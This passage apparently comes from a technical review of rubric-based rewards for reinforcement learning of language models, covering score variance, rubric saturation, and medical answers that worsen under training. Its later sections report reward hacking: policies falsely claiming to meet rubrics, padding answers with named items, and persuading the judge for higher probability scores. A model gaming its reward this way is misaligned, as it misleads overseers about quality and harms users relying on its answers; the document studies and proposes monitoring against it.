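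The full method gives more weight to questions that about half the group passes. With one score per response, it raised MaxRL's win rate to 57.2%, above the best result from repeated scoring. With GRPO, it raised the average score on three benchmarks from 46.9 to 48.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 44.2 to 44.9 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* takes the opposite approach and stretches small gaps between scores on each criterion. When a program measures how closely a response matches a reference text, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. If all the scores in a group are above the passing threshold, the method spreads them from 0.5 to 1, so 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Stretching makes sense here because small gaps between a program's scores are repeatable, but it would be riskier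 with a judge's probabilities.

### Rewards designed for variance

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, designed two rewards to spread the scores within GRPO groups. Both start from pass/fail verdicts on separate criteria. The first, called Hybrid, gives up to 15 points for the weighted share of positive criteria met, subtracts up to 4.5 for errors, and adds 5 if the response is perfect. The second, called Complexity, is

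$$r = 20\,\hat s^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right),$$

where $\hat s$ is the share of positive criteria met minus a penalty for errors, and $n$ is the number of criteria. The bonus for longer rubrics is meant to produce larger updates on difficult questions.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples.

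| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.362 |
| Weighted share, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.396 |
| One overall rating, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.412 |
| Hybrid | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.502 |

The choice of test questions can't explain differences this large, but they come from single training runs. The rubric-length bonus can't explain them either. All six responses in a group answer the same question and are scored with the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their scores by the same number. GRPO's division then cancels that number, along with the factor of 20.

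Both formulas give the same score to two responses that meet the same share of positive criteria and have the same penalty. Ahmadi and colleagues did not test their changes separately, so the improvement may come from how errors are treated, the extra credit for perfect or nearly perfect responses, or the use of each rubric's own point values instead of fixed weights. A clinician who reviewed 56 responses from the Complexity model rated 61% clinically acceptable and one unsafe.

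### Saturation and new rubrics

As a policy improves, its responses pass more of the criteria, and a fixed rubric separates fewer of them. Chen and colleagues first studied a method that updates the rubrics on a schedule. They trained one Qwen3-8B model to answer requests and write rubrics, alternating 50 steps on each task. A small Qwen judge read the whole rubric and gave each response one score. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups of responses with identical scores was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000, so the regular updates didn't prevent saturation.

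The RACE method starts updating the rubrics when too many groups have high scores with little spread. It also checks whether the responses in a low-spread group are nearly identical in wording and meaning. If they are, RACE drops the group, because a better rubric couldn't help much. Otherwise, it stores two of the responses and trains the rubric writer to separate them. The rubrics became more specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, later rubrics required the answer of 144 square units and an explanation of why the best shape is a square.

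Under RACE, 24.5% of groups still had identical scores during training, but this share did not rise over time. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of these groups and 0.2 or below in only 2.2%, so almost all the remaining ties were between responses the judge rated highly. The average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064, so scores moved closer together even though exact ties did not become more common.

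RACE's policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the scheduled method. RACE with a fixed schedule and its other features unchanged also averaged 71.3. The gain depends on the settings. Aiming for shorter training phases, or for dropping 10% of groups instead of 20%, lowered the average to 71.4.

RACE uses no outside labels. It rewards a new rubric for separating two responses in the same direction as the old rubric, so it can reinforce the old rubric's mistakes. If the old scores tied exactly, the direction is arbitrary, but only about 5% of the stored comparisons that Chen and colleagues examined were tied or nearly tied.

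Their results also show that the scorer that does best on fixed pairs may not train the best policy. A Skywork reward model scored highest on RewardBench 2, with 86.4 compared with 49.2 for RACE's rubrics, but it produced the weakest policy, with an average of 63.5.

### Higher scores and worse answers

A rubric can separate responses well, yet training on its scores can still make a policy's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this in medicine by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the weighted sum of pass/fail verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set, like the training rubrics, covers the specific content of each answer. The other contains criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

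Training raised the score on the first set from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered it on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0 and made the answers four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A model rather than clinicians applied these criteria, but its agreement with physicians' judgments was close to the average physician's (0.62 compared with 0.65).

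The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore miss the key decision and still score higher by mentioning extra items.

They then kept the same criteria but changed how they calculated the score from the verdicts. They also tested ProRubric, which rewrites the criteria as two to five broader requirements. Each requirement includes a condition that causes a response to fail that requirement, such as delaying urgent care.

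| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Content criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must pass together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, everything in one requirement | 36.9 | 33.5 |

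Changing only the aggregation method recovered about a third of the loss when the method used groups and nearly 40% when it used an overall rating. No version came close to the untrained policy on the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers alone made little difference.

The last row shows that ties are sometimes the smaller problem. With everything in one requirement, all the responses had the same score in about two thirds of GRPO groups. The policy still did as well on the physicians' criteria as with the full ProRubric, and much better than with the weighted sum. It did slightly worse on content, perhaps because it had less to learn from.

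The harm also depends on the subject. After training on weighted sums, a similar measure of whether answers suited the user fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing. In science, changing the aggregation without rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

### Room to please the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias. For example, *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric, even in responses that lacked the requested explanation. The judge sometimes gave these responses high scores.

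Probability-based scores could give a policy more room to gain reward by persuading the judge. Suppose a confident claim raises the judge's probability of a pass from 0.80 to 0.95. The verdict was already a pass, so hard aggregation gives no extra reward, while probability-based scoring adds 0.15. If the claim instead raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, hard aggregation adds 1 and probability-based scoring adds 0.10. If the judge's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain would be about the same under both methods. But late in training, when most criteria already pass, hard aggregation leaves little to gain from persuasion. Probability-based scoring still rewards small increases in the judge's confidence, and GRPO can amplify them.

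No one seems to have directly tested how training a policy on probabilities compares with training it on verdicts. The nearest comparison, between Xie and colleagues' 8B probe and 8B written verdicts, changed the judge as well as the kind of score. A direct test would use the same judge, rubrics and requests to train one policy on each kind of score.

One way to evaluate the results, used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to have three stronger models apply the training rubrics to the same responses and count a criterion as met only if all three agree. A growing gap between their scores and the training judge's would suggest that the policy is learning to exploit that judge. This comparison can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out, so the evaluation would also need separate criteria or comparisons without a rubric.

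### What to log during training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a stronger judge's scores every 20 training steps, along with its disagreements with the training judge. A developer who uses rubric scores could log:

- **Ties:** the share of tied pairs and of groups with identical scores, with separate figures for groups where all scores are high and where all are low.
- **Spread and noise:** the standard deviation within groups before GRPO's division, and the standard deviation when the judge scores the same response again.
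- **Disagreement between judges:** the training judge's average score minus a stronger judge's, and the share of criteria that only the training judge passes. A constant gap may just mean that one judge is more lenient, so the change over time matters more.
- **Quality outside the rubric:** scores on criteria that the developer keeps out of training, or comparisons with the untrained policy by a judge that sees no rubric.
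- **Style:** response length and the share of responses that claim to meet the requirements.
- **Confidence:** for probability-based scores, how much of the increase in reward comes from criteria whose verdicts did not change.
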